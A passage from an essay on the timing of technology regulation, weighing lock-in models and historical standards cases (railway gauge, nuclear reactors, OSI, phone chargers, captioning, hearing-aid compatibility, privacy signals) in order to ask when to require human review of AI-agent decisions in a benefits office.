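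The patient policymaker should also wait until the leader is about to lock in, because each new adopter reveals a little more about which standard people prefer. Suppose 52 per cent of people prefer the better standard, and a standard locks in once it leads by 20 adopters. Cabral and Kretschmer's formulas imply that the better standard wins 83 per cent of the time without intervention. Intervening when one standard leads by 10 raises this to 85 per cent, and intervening just before lock-in raises it to 89 per cent.

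But this advice to wait depends on strong assumptions: the policymaker gets only one chance to intervene, knows exactly how large a lead causes lock-in, and loses nothing by waiting. A real regulator who aims for the last moment and misses it by a few adopters achieves nothing. The very patient policymaker also gives no weight to the people she steers towards the weaker standard, who may become "angry orphans" if that standard loses. When the policymaker is only moderately patient, Cabral and Kretschmer think the best policy may be to favour neither standard.

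They suggest that patience should also depend on how long a technology will last. Digital audio tape seemed likely to have a short life, so it made sense to focus on its existing users, whereas colour television was going to serve many future users. In AI, a particular model may be like the tape, and an agent protocol may be like colour television. If so, a regulator should take a longer view of the protocol, even though the model attracts more attention.

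A human-inclusion rule doesn't require the regulator to pick a winner among competing protocols. For example, a law could require any protocol that carries benefits decisions to include a way to request human review, and the requirement would apply whichever protocol prevailed. The regulator would still be guessing about whether such requests work in practice. Governments have less room to stay neutral when they are large customers. When the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, it helped set the course for civilian nuclear power, and Cabral and Kretschmer cite researchers who consider the design inferior to its rivals.

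In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to cause serious damage. Society learns over time whether the danger is real, and if it is, some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. The best course in their model is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose.

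Unregulated firms adopt AI too quickly when they don't bear all the damage it causes. A uniform rule across sectors helps but generally isn't enough, because sectors differ in how much harm they could suffer. On this reasoning, a benefits agency might hold back from fully automated decisions while online shops go ahead. The agency would keep its staffed offices open, so waiting for evidence would not use up the time left to set rules. This only works if somebody has the authority to slow adoption. And when the evidence comes from use, an agency that automates fewer decisions learns less about how automated decisions go wrong.

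*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers racing to build a dominant AI system. A careful developer pays for safety precautions, while a careless one skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but has a chance *r* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

In a short race, the final prize matters more than anything earned along the way. Two careful developers share it equally, so each gets half. Two careless ones finish *s* times sooner and each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *r*, so in the same units of prize per unit of time, each expects *s*(1 − *r*)/2. They would both do better to be careful if

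*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

When a careless developer meets a careful one, however, it takes the whole prize unless it has a setback, and the careful one gets nothing. Allowing for this temptation, developers will tend to become careful only if

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If carelessness makes development 50 per cent faster, regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between about 33 and 78 per cent. In that range, developers would all be better off being careful, but competition makes them careless. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without regulation. Below 33 per cent, regulation reduces their gains by slowing them down.

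In a long race, earnings in each round outweigh the distant prize, which changes the results. With a 60 per cent risk of a setback, for example, careless developers take over in a short race but careful ones take over in a long race. In some conditions, Han and colleagues would even encourage developers in a long race to take more risks. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how long the race will last before choosing a rule, but this is hard to know at the start. Han and colleagues themselves cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason for using a model when the data don't yet exist.

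In the model, social welfare is the average payoff to the developers in the race. The results are similar when a setback also harms the other developers, but losses to anyone else, such as a disability claimant, still aren't counted. A supplier that leaves out human review might finish sooner and suffer no setback, while the claimant loses her benefits. Relying on the model may therefore mean rejecting a rule that would be worthwhile if her losses were counted.

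### Objections to the dilemma

Collingridge did not think his dilemma was hopeless, and much of his book is about keeping technologies correctable. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Audley Genus and Andy Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his work. They also think "control" is too narrow an aim, because it focuses attention on whether someone can steer a technology rather than on who gets to take part and who has to answer for the result. This correction is useful for the benefits office, where a regulator may have power early and lose it later, but the claimant has very little at either stage unless someone gives it to her.

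Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), doubt that modern technologies fit the dilemma's assumptions. The dilemma assumes that a technology has distinct early and late stages, that its effects are unknown in the early stage, and that identifiable actors have the power to control it then.

The case of AI agents gives some support to their doubts. An agency may use a mature model through a new protocol, so one layer can be at an early stage while another is at a late one. Some of the relevant knowledge also exists from the start. Officials made mistakes long before they had computers, so it is already clear that people sometimes need to appeal against a refusal. How to design the appeal is still uncertain, partly because we don't know how many requests reviewers will receive or whether they will really examine each file rather than just approve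 the AI system's decision.

Waiting does not always produce the evidence a regulator needs. In Cabral and Kretschmer's model, the policymaker learns nothing more once a standard has locked in, because everyone then chooses it regardless of their own preference. A government that waits will learn more about the harm the dominant system does, but if the alternative was abandoned, like the steam car in Arthur's example, the government may never find out how well it would have worked.

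## What do earlier technical standards show?

Whether to act early depends heavily on *q*, the chance that the opportunity to set a rule will pass before the evidence arrives. Nobody can calculate *q* for AI, but past attempts by governments and companies to change technical standards show what makes a late change easy, difficult or close to impossible.

### Railway gauge in Britain

Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the two rails. Ordinary trains can't run from one gauge onto another, so where two gauges met, workers had to move the freight to a different train.

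George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway between 1826 and 1830, using the 4 ft 8 in gauge of the coal lines near Newcastle plus half an inch to give the wheels more room. The Great Western Railway later chose 7 ft, hoping for more speed and stability. By 1845 Britain had about 1,900 miles of railway in Stephenson's gauge and fewer than 300 in the broad gauge. The broad-gauge engines did better in a royal commission's trials, but the commission recommended Stephenson's gauge, mainly because so much more of it existed.

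Parliament then passed the Gauge Act of 1846. New passenger lines in Great Britain had to use 4 ft 8½ in unless a special Act allowed another gauge, and existing lines could keep their gauge. The Great Western obtained exceptions, and its broad-gauge network kept growing into the 1860s. The company also laid a third rail along many routes so that trains of both gauges could use them, and designed some of its later engines for easy conversion. In May 1892, about 4,000 men converted the last roughly 170 miles over a single weekend.

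Britain took 46 years to get rid of a minority standard, but the Act kept the broad gauge from spreading far beyond the Great Western's own territory, so the eventual cost fell mainly on one company and its customers. It also set Ireland's gauge at 5 ft 3 in, which Irish railways still use. The difference did little harm because no train had to cross the Irish Sea.

### Railway gauge in North America

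North America had more track gauges and fewer laws governing them. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*, counts nine regions in the 1860s, each with its own prevailing gauge. Engineers mostly used the gauge they had used before, and later lines were built to match neighbouring ones. One Ohio company reportedly bought a New Jersey locomotive because its promoters liked the whistle, then built track to fit the locomotive's 4 ft 10 in gauge. That line became the core of a network covering most of the state.

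Puffert also calculates that, without a change of gauge, an average point on the network could reach 18 per cent of the continent's track in 1860 and 90 per cent in 1890.

In 1832, when the first commercial railway lines were only just opening, an unsigned article in the *American Rail-road Journal* predicted that the lines would eventually meet and that their different gauges would cause endless transfers and delays. It said that a law in two or three of the main states would probably be enough to prevent this. According to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology's problems are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, but this forecast was right and came when changing gauge would have cost almost nothing. The states did not act on it, and few railway builders expected a national network.

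When legislatures intervened, the results varied. Canadian legislators had watched Britain's troubles and wanted a national standard, so in 1851 they required a new railway across Ontario to use a gauge of 5 ft 6 in. The company had planned on 4 ft 8½ in, to connect with United States lines on either side. The railway opened in 1854, and by 1866 the company had laid a third rail for American traffic, with American railways paying a substantial share of the cost. The main Canadian network began converting to the narrower gauge in 1872. The legislators were right to want a common gauge, but they chose one with a Canadian network in mind when most of the valuable traffic crossed the border.

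The US Congress did better with the first transcontinental railway. President Lincoln had chosen a 5 ft gauge, but Congress changed it to 4 ft 8½ in after railways already using that gauge lobbied for it. North Carolina used gauge law for the opposite purpose, banning its southern neighbours' 5 ft gauge to steer trade towards its own ports.

By the 1880s most of the United States used a track gauge of 4 ft 8½ in, but the South still used 5 ft. A few southern lines with strong northern connections converted between 1881 and 1885, which put their competitors at a disadvantage and created new places within the South where the gauge changed. The remaining companies agreed to convert together to 4 ft 9 in, which was close enough to 4 ft 8½ in for trains to run on both. Beginning on 31 May 1886, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours.

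Converting the South's railways was surprisingly cheap. Puffert gives an estimate of $150 a mile for track and equipment, compared with $1,066 a mile for track alone on a 6 ft line converted in 1871. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) puts the total for the South at no less than $1.2 million, or about $31 million in modern money. One of the smaller railways spent about 1.6 times the yearly cost of its breaks of gauge, so if conversion removed that whole cost, it paid for itself in under twenty months.

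However, these companies belonged to a cartel. Gross argues that the cartel gave them a place to coordinate and let them recover the expense by keeping prices up. On the shorter routes in his sample, the railways' share of freight from the North rose from 40 to 56 per cent as traffic shifted from steamships. Total shipments did not measurably change. The cartel did not lower its prices, so the companies that agreed to change the standard kept the savings. Shippers had no part in the agreement and got a more convenient service, but not a cheaper one.

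The change was also easier because the southern lines were joining a larger network, as the Great Western did in 1892. Converting the whole continent to a different gauge would be harder. Most of the railway engineers Puffert consulted thought a wider gauge would be slightly better than today's, but the gain is too small to justify replacing a continental standard.

### Nuclear reactors

A government helped to settle which type of nuclear reactor became standard, though it was not really trying to, unlike the government that set out to settle the gauge question in Britain. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In the 1950s and 1960s they had serious rivals, including British and French reactors that used graphite and gas, and Canadian ones that used heavy water.

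The US Navy needed a compact reactor for submarines and concentrated on light-water designs. The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955, and the Navy's reactor programme also led the work on the first large American nuclear power station, which opened in 1957. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to this early adoption and development. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, engineers already had experience with light water and its suppliers were established. Cowan presents light water as a possibly inferior technology that won through increasing returns.

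It is less certain that light water reactors were inferior to their rivals than that they had a head start. As with the steam car, the comparison is hard to make, because light water has thousands of reactor-years of experience and most rival designs have far fewer.

The manufacturers then sped up the process by selling early plants ready to run at a fixed price. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) records significant losses on 14 of them. The low prices led many electricity companies to underestimate the cost of later plants, which were sold without a fixed price. Accurate figures for construction and operating costs became available only after electricity companies had ordered most of the existing American plants.

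This matters for the advice to wait and learn, because in Cabral and Kretschmer's model each new adopter reveals something about which standard is better. Here buyers learned little from earlier orders, because they had not yet seen the results. An agency that watched its neighbours buy AI agents would also learn little if none of them had yet been through a year of appeals.

The move to light-water reactors proved only partly reversible. Nobody can convert a finished light-water plant into a gas-cooled one at a sensible price, and a plant may run for sixty years. But the electricity grid can carry power from any kind of reactor, so a country can build a different design next to the old one. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors, and China brought a new gas-cooled plant into commercial operation in 2023. The obstacle for a rival design is that it needs its own fuel supply, trained staff and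 safety approval, all of which light water already has. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969, and Britain, which persisted longer with gas, opened a light-water plant in 1995.

### Computer networks

Unlike the Navy, which had no plan to set a civilian standard, the US government did plan one for computer networks, and the plan failed. Two families of protocols competed in the 1980s. TCP/IP came from researchers working for ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was a more comprehensive set, which companies, telephone monopolies and governments had been negotiating through international standards bodies since the late 1970s.

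OSI looked like the safe choice. IEEE Spectrum's history of the project, *OSI*, describes how computer companies, European governments and even the US Defense Department came to support it. The internet's managers did not allow commercial traffic on its government-subsidised backbone until 1992, so in the 1980s a business that wanted to connect different makes of computer had few other options. According to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015), governments in almost every country actively opposed the internet's protocols, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology.

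In 1988 the US Commerce Department announced that federal agencies would have to buy OSI products. *GOSIP Overview*, a guide to the resulting government standard, dates the standard's formal adoption to February 1989 and its enforcement to August 1990. The rule covered new networking equipment and major upgrades. NIST, the federal standards institute, said its aims included a larger commercial market for OSI and lower costs through a wider choice of suppliers. A summary reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, called it essential for agencies to invest in OSI "beginning now" so that they would be ready for services that did not yet exist.

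OSI's services came too slowly. Its rules let every interested party join the negotiations, and when computer and telephone engineers could not agree on a basic design, they included options for both. Suppliers had to buy the specifications on paper, one copy at a time. TCP/IP was free, it worked, and ARPA had paid for versions that ran on popular operating systems. In 1989, an OSI advocate received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

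The rule also covered only what agencies bought and did not ban them from using anything else, according to a passage quoted in *GOSIP & compliance*, a thread on a mailing list about internet history. Many network administrators therefore kept running TCP/IP. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that observers believed agencies left most of the OSI products they bought unopened.

According to Bradner's *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994), the government convened a panel because the use of TCP/IP kept growing despite the official standard, OSI. Bradner was active in the body that maintains the internet's standards, and he welcomed the panel's draft, which would put those standards on an equal footing with OSI. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications* (1995) then removed the requirement to specify OSI, which had been in force for less than five years, and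 let agencies choose among open, voluntary standards.

This was a case of the "blind giants" problem, in which a large buyer commits itself before anyone can tell which protocols will succeed. But ignorance is only part of the explanation, because another early mandate did succeed. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network. ARPA controlled that network, which had only a few hundred computers, so contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. The later rule governed only what agencies bought, and they could comply without changing how their networks ran.

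A human-inclusion rule could fail in the same way. If the law required the benefits agency to buy software with a human-review function, the agency could buy the software, never assign anyone to review cases and still pass an audit of its purchases. A better rule would make the legal effect of a refusal depend on whether the claimant could reach a reviewer.

The OSI mandate's weakness also limited the damage. Agencies wasted money, but they could still use the protocols that worked. If the government had banned TCP/IP from federal networks in 1990, it might have had more success with OSI, but the mistake would have been more expensive.

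TCP/IP has since become hard to change. Its designers provided too few addresses for a worldwide network, and engineers defined a replacement, IPv6, in 1996. IPv6 carried about 1 per cent of internet traffic by 2013, and nearly half of Google's users connected through it by 2025. No single authority could switch off the old addresses the way ARPA had switched off the old protocol.

### Phone chargers

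The European Union's rule on phone chargers came late but worked quickly. In 2009, when phones used about 30 kinds of charger, the European Commission persuaded the main manufacturers to sign a voluntary agreement on the micro-USB connector. Over the next decade, the number of types fell to three. Apple complied by offering an adapter, and in 2012 it introduced its own connector, Lightning. Accessory makers then built a great deal of equipment for Lightning, and customers bought it.

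A 2022 EU directive made a newer connector, USB-C, compulsory on new phones, tablets, cameras and several other devices from the end of 2024, and on laptops from April 2026. Apple had objected that a compulsory connector would discourage innovation, but it switched the iPhone to USB-C in 2023, more than a year before the deadline, and sold the new version worldwide. The Commission expected consumers to save about €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers, but iPhone owners had to replace or adapt their Lightning accessories when they bought a new phone.

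Three things made the late change manageable. The directive did not apply to phones people already owned. Most people replace a phone within a few years, so the old connector would disappear without anyone having to throw away a working device. USB-C was also already common, including on Apple's laptops and some of its tablets, so the EU was moving one large holdout to a standard most of the industry had accepted.

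The EU also benefited from waiting, because a 2009 mandate would have required micro-USB, which the industry was replacing within a decade. To avoid the same problem with USB-C, the directive lets the Commission update the technical requirements as charging develops. Apple's objection is still reasonable, because a company with a better connector must now persuade regulators as well as customers before it can sell a phone with only that connector.

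### How a gateway lowers the price of being late

A gateway can spread the cost of a late change over many years. The best-known example comes from electricity. Thomas Edison's first power stations in the 1880s supplied direct current, which flows in one direction. At the low voltages that were safe for customers, it lost too much energy to travel far, so each station served a small district. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, could travel farther because a transformer could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end.

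By the time this advantage was obvious, city centres were full of direct-current cables, motors and lifts. The rotary converter, which appeared around 1888, connected the two systems by turning alternating current into direct current. A company could generate alternating current at a large, distant station, convert it at a substation in the city and feed it into the old cables. Customers did not have to change anything. New districts could use alternating current from the start, and old buildings could switch when their equipment wore out. The last direct-current customer in New York lost the service in 2007, 125 years after Edison's first station opened there.

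A simple example shows the saving. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a software system that cost 10 and lasts ten years, and the systems are of all ages, so on average each has half its value left. A new rule requires something the old systems cannot do. If every office must replace its system at once, the offices throw away

1,000 × 5 = 5,000

Now suppose a gateway can connect the old systems to the new requirement. It costs 200 to build and 50 a year to run, and the offices need it until the last old system wears out in ten years. The total is

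200 + 10 × 50 = 700

The gateway reduces the loss from acting late by 86 per cent, so a regulator who is unsure whether to act can wait longer.

Railways used this method by adding a third rail. The Erie Railroad, a 6 ft gauge line in New York, added one to its main route between 1873 and 1878. According to Puffert, this let more than 20 companies, with 1,500 miles of branch lines, convert at their own pace. Engines that could not be converted stayed in use until the end of their useful lives.

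But some gateways work badly. The Grand Trunk Railway in Canada tried wheels that adjusted to different gauges and gave up on them. Other companies lifted each car with a steam hoist and exchanged its wheel sets, which took a few minutes for a car but much longer for a whole train. According to Gross, this also required yards full of spare wheel sets, extra buildings and more clerks. The mismatched cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

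A gateway that works well removes the pressure to change. Engineers eased the shortage of internet addresses with devices that let a household or office share one address. This kept the internet growing, but it also gave network owners a reason to put off IPv6.

In the invented benefits office, a gateway might turn the claimant's request for human review into an ordinary case in the agency's telephone system. Hospitals and other agencies would not have to update anything. However, a gateway can only connect functions that exist on both sides. The rotary converter worked because both systems supplied electric power. A gateway could not suspend the refusal if the agency's deciding agent had no function for doing so.

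### What separates reversible from irreversible lock-in

| Case | When rivals coexisted | Who intervened, and when | Cost of changing later | Did the window reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railway gauge | 1830s to 1892 | Parliament, in 1846, for new lines | Decades of running two gauges, mostly for one company | Yes, for joining the majority |
| North American railway gauge | 1830s to 1880s | Mainly the railways; Canadian legislators in 1851 | About $150 a mile in the South, much more on some other lines | Yes, for joining the majority |
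| Nuclear reactors | 1950s onwards | The US Navy and government, from around 1950 | A new plant, fuel supply and safety approval | Only for new plants |
| Computer networks | Late 1970s to mid-1990s | ARPA in 1983; federal purchasing rule from 1990 | Unused OSI products; decades of work on IPv6 | Not for OSI; slowly for IPv6 |
| Phone chargers | 2012 to 2023, for Lightning and USB | The EU, in 2022, for new devices | New cables and adapters over a few years | Yes, with each new phone |

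None of these standards was locked in absolutely. David explains path dependence with the mathematical idea of an absorbing state, which a system can never leave once it enters. Real standards usually have some chance of ending each year, and the size of that chance affects how long people must wait for a change. At 5 per cent a year, a standard has an even chance of ending within 14 years, but at 1 per cent this takes 69 years, longer than many of the people it affects can wait.

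How long equipment lasts affects how likely a standard is to change, because owners can adopt a new standard cheaply when they have to buy new equipment anyway. People replace phones every few years and reactors every few decades. But long life is no obstacle when owners can alter the equipment instead of replacing it. Southern railroad track could last for many years, and changing its gauge mostly meant pulling up spikes and pushing a rail sideways. Software is more like the track than the reactor, as long as somebody still understands it and has the right to change it.

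The difficulty of changing a standard can depend more on how many owners must agree than on the physical work. ARPA could change its network alone, and the southern railways already had an organisation through which they could agree on a date for the change. IPv6 needed separate decisions by network operators, equipment makers and websites worldwide, many of whom gained little by moving first. Puffert suggests that gauge differences survive on other continents either because traffic is too light to justify the cost of conversion, or because the railways belong to different states and cannot easily share the gains.

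A strong buyer or state can replace this agreement with an order, but size alone does not ensure compliance. The US government was a very large customer for computer networks and still could not make its own administrators use OSI. They could leave OSI products unused after buying them, whereas Apple could not ignore the EU's requirement in the same way because the EU could keep its phones off the market.

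The direction of the change matters at least as much as any of these. The successful late changes in the table brought a minority into line with a standard that was already larger. Such a change helps people left on an incompatible system, but a late human-inclusion rule would often have to change the majority standard itself. If every hospital and agency had to update its software before a request for review could get through, the task would be more like IPv6 than the charger directive. It would be much closer to the charger directive if old systems could pass the request along and only the agency that made the decision had to act on it. A protocol's designers can settle this early by making sure that systems forward messages they do not recognise, even if the review message itself is left for later.

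### Why famous cases mislead

We cannot estimate *q* from these cases because they were not chosen at random. Economists study light-water reactors because one design came to dominate, and QWERTY is famous because it survived. Few people write histories of standards that lost their lead after three years, or of markets that two formats shared without trouble. Estimating the risk of lock-in from the famous examples would therefore give too high a figure.

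The bias also runs in the opposite direction. The southern conversion is famous because crews changed 13,000 miles of track in two days, and a region that considered converting but decided against it would attract less attention. The burdens in these cases are also easier to count when they fell on organisations that kept accounts. The railways recorded what they spent on wheel sets, but nobody kept a comparable record of the people who gave up on a journey or a purchase because the systems did not connect.

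A fairer test would list every competing standard at an early date and follow all of them, including the ones that later disappeared. Puffert's study comes close to this for railway gauge. In the 1860s, three of his nine regions already used 4 ft 8½ in. By 1886, railways in the other six had converted nearly all their track to that gauge or a compatible one, which is a high rate of reversal. Many of the narrow-gauge lines that promoters built after 1870 also converted, but others stayed isolated until their owners closed them. Fewer than 100 miles of these lines now remain in the United States, all for tourists.

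## What happened when inclusion was required early, and when it came late?

Rules that give disabled people access to televisions, telephones and websites are a closer comparison than railway gauge, because their purpose was to stop technical systems from leaving people out. They came at different stages of each technology, and some were legally binding while others were only advice. Two privacy signals in web browsers also help test the effect of legal force, because they worked in almost the same way but only one had a law behind it.

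### Captions in every new television

American broadcasters began sending closed captions in 1980. The text travelled in a hidden line of the television signal, and viewers needed a separate decoder box to see it. The box still cost $180 to $200 when the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported on it. Gallaudet University's *Closed Captioning Takes Firmer Ground* reports that fewer than 200,000 had been sold by 1988. The Christian Science Monitor's *Closed-Caption Television Finally Comes Into Its Own* reports half a million sold by 1990, equal to less than 1 per cent of households with a television.

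Decoders were hard to connect as well as expensive. In *A New Civil Right* (2006), Karen Peltz Strauss, a lawyer who took part in several of these campaigns, mentions a 70-year-old who paid two repairmen $98 to connect one to a television, video recorder and cable box, but neither could work out the wiring. Many programmes also had no captions, which gave viewers little reason to buy a decoder. Captioning an hour of television cost $1,000 to $2,000, and broadcasters had little reason to pay for it while few viewers had decoders. In 1989 nearly all prime-time network programmes had captions, but only about 90 of 1,400 local stations captioned their news.

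Congress broke this circle by requiring the decoder to be built into the television. Under the *Television Decoder Circuitry Act of 1990*, every set with a screen of 13 inches or more, whether made in the United States or imported, had to contain one from 1 July 1993. The size was a compromise between deaf viewers' groups, which had supported exempting only screens of five inches or less, and the manufacturers' trade association, the Electronic Industries Association (EIA). The EIA opposed the bill, but said that if Congress insisted, it should exempt screens under 20 inches and cover only one model in each larger size. The EIA's proposal would have covered 40 per cent of televisions, while the 13-inch rule covered 96 per cent of new ones.

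The Act put decoders into roughly 19 million of the about 20 million televisions Americans bought each year. At that rate, manufacturers supplied as many decoders in ten days as they had sold in the previous ten years. These figures don't measure how many people turned the captions on.

The decoder could show captions only if someone had written them. Congress expected that a larger audience would encourage broadcasters to caption more programmes, but in 1996 it passed a separate law requiring them to do so. According to the National Association of the Deaf, the requirement took full effect for new English-language programmes in 2006, with some exemptions.

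The 1990 Act came late, when Americans had owned televisions for decades and captions were ten years old. The delay was manageable because people replaced their sets anyway, as they later did with phones and chargers. Congress also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, to keep captions available as video technology changed. The National Association of the Deaf's *Television Decoder Circuitry Act* describes how the FCC extended the rule to digital televisions, set-top boxes and some computers. Congress had to pass another statute in 2010 to cover captions for online video.

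### The exemption for mobile phones

Many hearing aids contain a telecoil, a small coil that picks up a telephone's magnetic field and so avoids background noise. The *Hearing Aid Compatibility Act of 1988* gave manufacturers one year to make new landline phones work with hearing aids and three years to do the same for cordless phones. It exempted mobile phones, which people then regarded as a supplement to ordinary phones.

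The FCC had to review this exemption periodically and end or limit it if doing so served the public interest, keeping it would harm people with hearing loss, and compatible phones were feasible and not too expensive to sell. In principle, this was a sensible way to wait for evidence.

The first mobile phones were analogue and usually worked with hearing aids, but digital phones send rapid pulses that can make a hearing aid buzz. *A New Civil Right* describes a timely warning that Strauss received in a 1992 call from Dan Bart, a veteran of the telephone industry's earlier disputes over hearing aids. Bart suggested that the "window of opportunity" for building in access might close once companies had put digital services into use. Advocates asked the FCC to find out how companies would serve disabled customers before giving them licences. The FCC refused, and in 1994 it set up an auction of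 more than 2,000 digital licences.

In June 1995 a coalition petitioned the FCC to end the exemption. One member had a commercial motive, because it represented investors in a digital technology that caused less buzzing than its main rival. The wireless industry called the petition speculative and premature, since researchers had only just begun to study the problem. But the results were not due until late 1996, after the new phones were supposed to go on sale. In the earlier calculation, *q* was close to 1 for designing access into the first digital phones and much lower for adding it to later models.

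The FCC did not limit the exemption until July 2003. By then 88 per cent of American wireless customers, about 125 million people, had digital service. The *Separate Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* (2003) acknowledged that the exemption had stood for fifteen years. The new rule covered only some phone models, and its first deadline was in September 2005.

Later rules raised the share of models that manufacturers had to make compatible to 66 per cent in 2018 and 85 per cent in 2021. In *Achieving 100% Wireless Handset Model Hearing Aid Compatibility* (2024), the FCC required all models to comply and gave manufacturers until mid-December 2026. According to the law firm TLP's *FCC Publishes 100% HAC R&O in Fed. Reg* (2024), the smaller carriers have until June 2028, nearly forty years after Congress gave landline manufacturers one year to comply.

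Digital interference was a harder engineering problem than fitting a telecoil connection to a landline, so the exemption explains only part of the delay. More than 100 engineers, researchers and consumers spent four years on a system for rating which phones would work with which hearing aids. But the exemption made it easy to do nothing, because it continued even if the FCC never reviewed it. The FCC had promised a review at least every five years and let more than a decade pass without one.

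The FCC chose a better default in 2002. It allowed carriers to close their analogue networks from February 2008, but said it would postpone the date if compatible digital phones were not available by then. Delay would now cost the carriers money, because they would have to keep running two networks. The rule also kept the older service available to people who could not yet use the new one, much as a staffed office would in the benefits example.

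Australia already had digital networks when people noticed the problem. The government told hearing-aid manufacturers to improve their products instead of ordering phone companies to redesign theirs. American advocates feared the same outcome, because hearing aids could cost thousands of dollars and health insurance usually did not cover them. When a rule comes late, the people it is meant to include can end up paying for the changes themselves.

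### Web guidelines

The web received accessibility guidance much earlier in its development. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines in 1999. They explain, for example, how to describe an image so that a screen reader can read the description aloud to a blind person.

The guidelines are binding only where a law or contract adopts them. US federal agencies have had to meet accessibility standards since 2001. The main American disability law, passed in 1990, does not mention websites, and courts have disagreed about how far it covers private ones. The European Accessibility Act, which covers many consumer services, took effect on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026).

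WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, tests the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. A table by the web designer Ott shows that 97.8 per cent had detectable failures in 2019, 94.8 per cent in 2025 and 95.9 per cent in 2026, the same as in 2024. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per page also rose in the past year, from 51 to 56.1.

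A page fails if it has even one patch of faint text, so the headline figure is a poor measure of how bad most pages are. WebAIM (2025) found that 23.4 per cent of pages had five errors or fewer. But software cannot detect every barrier. Accesibilidad en la Web's *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026) quotes the conclusion of WebAIM's latest survey that certainly fewer than 4.1 per cent of pages met the guidelines in full.

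The cost of retrofitting is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures. In 2025, six types of error made up 96 per cent of those WebAIM detected. They included faint text, images without descriptions and form fields without labels, which are mostly simple to correct.

Legal duties may reduce errors. Home pages with .gov addresses, which belong to American public bodies, averaged 19.6 errors in 2025, compared with 51 for the whole sample. However, government pages also carry little advertising, and pages with ads tended to have more errors, with those using Google's AdSense averaging 65.5. The European law has not yet visibly improved the worldwide figures, but WebAIM's 2026 scan took place only eight months after the law took effect and included many sites the law doesn't cover.

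Web pages also differ from televisions in that millions of people write them and can introduce new errors with any change, whereas a few manufacturers could put a decoder into nearly every television. The closest equivalent to the decoder is the software people use to build sites. In 2025, pages made with Webflow averaged 28.4 errors and those made with 1C-Bitrix averaged 97, though differences between their customers may explain part of the gap. WordPress ran almost a quarter of the pages in the survey, and its average of 50 errors was close to the average for the whole sample. WordPress users add their own designs, text and images, so improving the software would not fix all the errors in what they add.

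### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a setting that made a browser send websites a request not to track the user. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the main browsers offered it by 2012. Websites received these requests from the start, but the law did not require them to comply, and most ignored them.

Advertisers and privacy groups could not agree on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned Do Not Track on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that the setting no longer expressed a user's choice. From 2014 California required sites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track signals, but a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored them. The W3C closed its working group on the standard in 2019, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

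Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, uses almost the same technique. But businesses covered by California's privacy law must treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share the user's personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, who alleged among other things that it had ignored such signals. The case shows that a law like this also needs someone to enforce it.

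California has since dealt with placement too, through a 2025 law that requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027. When the law passed, Chrome and Safari did not have Global Privacy Control built in, so most people had to install an extension or change browsers to opt out this way.

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control come closest to isolating the effect of legal force, because their technology is nearly the same. Do Not Track had an eleven-year head start and wider browser support, but Global Privacy Control is the one websites have a legal reason to obey. Its meaning is also clearer, because California law defines the request, whereas nobody settled what Do Not Track required. A protocol message requesting human review would likewise need both a definition and a duty to respond. Otherwise, an agency could accept the message and still go ahead with the refusal.

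### What early action changed

The measures that came earliest in a technology's life, the web guidelines and Do Not Track, achieved the least. Landline phones and televisions were mature products when Congress acted, and access spread quickly because the law bound a small number of manufacturers who were already making replacements. Whether a rule was binding and whom it applied to therefore seem to have mattered more than how early it came. But four or five cases that differ in many ways are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

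Timing mattered most for mobile phones. If the FCC had acted on the 1995 petition, it could have required access for hearing-aid users before most customers switched to digital service. The later rules still worked, but by then these users had lost years of access.

### Does retrofitting cost more?

People who favour early rules often say that it is cheaper to design access in than to add it later. Captioning is the only one of these cases with a direct price comparison. In 1993, the Los Angeles Times put the price of a separate decoder at $180 to $200 and that of built-in circuitry at $5 to $20, so the separate decoder cost between nine and forty times as much.

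But every buyer pays for a built-in decoder, whereas only people who want captions buy a box. The EIA called the mandate a "regressive excise tax" for this reason, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Whether the built-in version saves money overall depends on how many buyers would otherwise need a $180 box:

| Estimated cost of a built-in decoder | Who gave the estimate | Cheaper overall if captions are needed on more than |
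|---|---|---|
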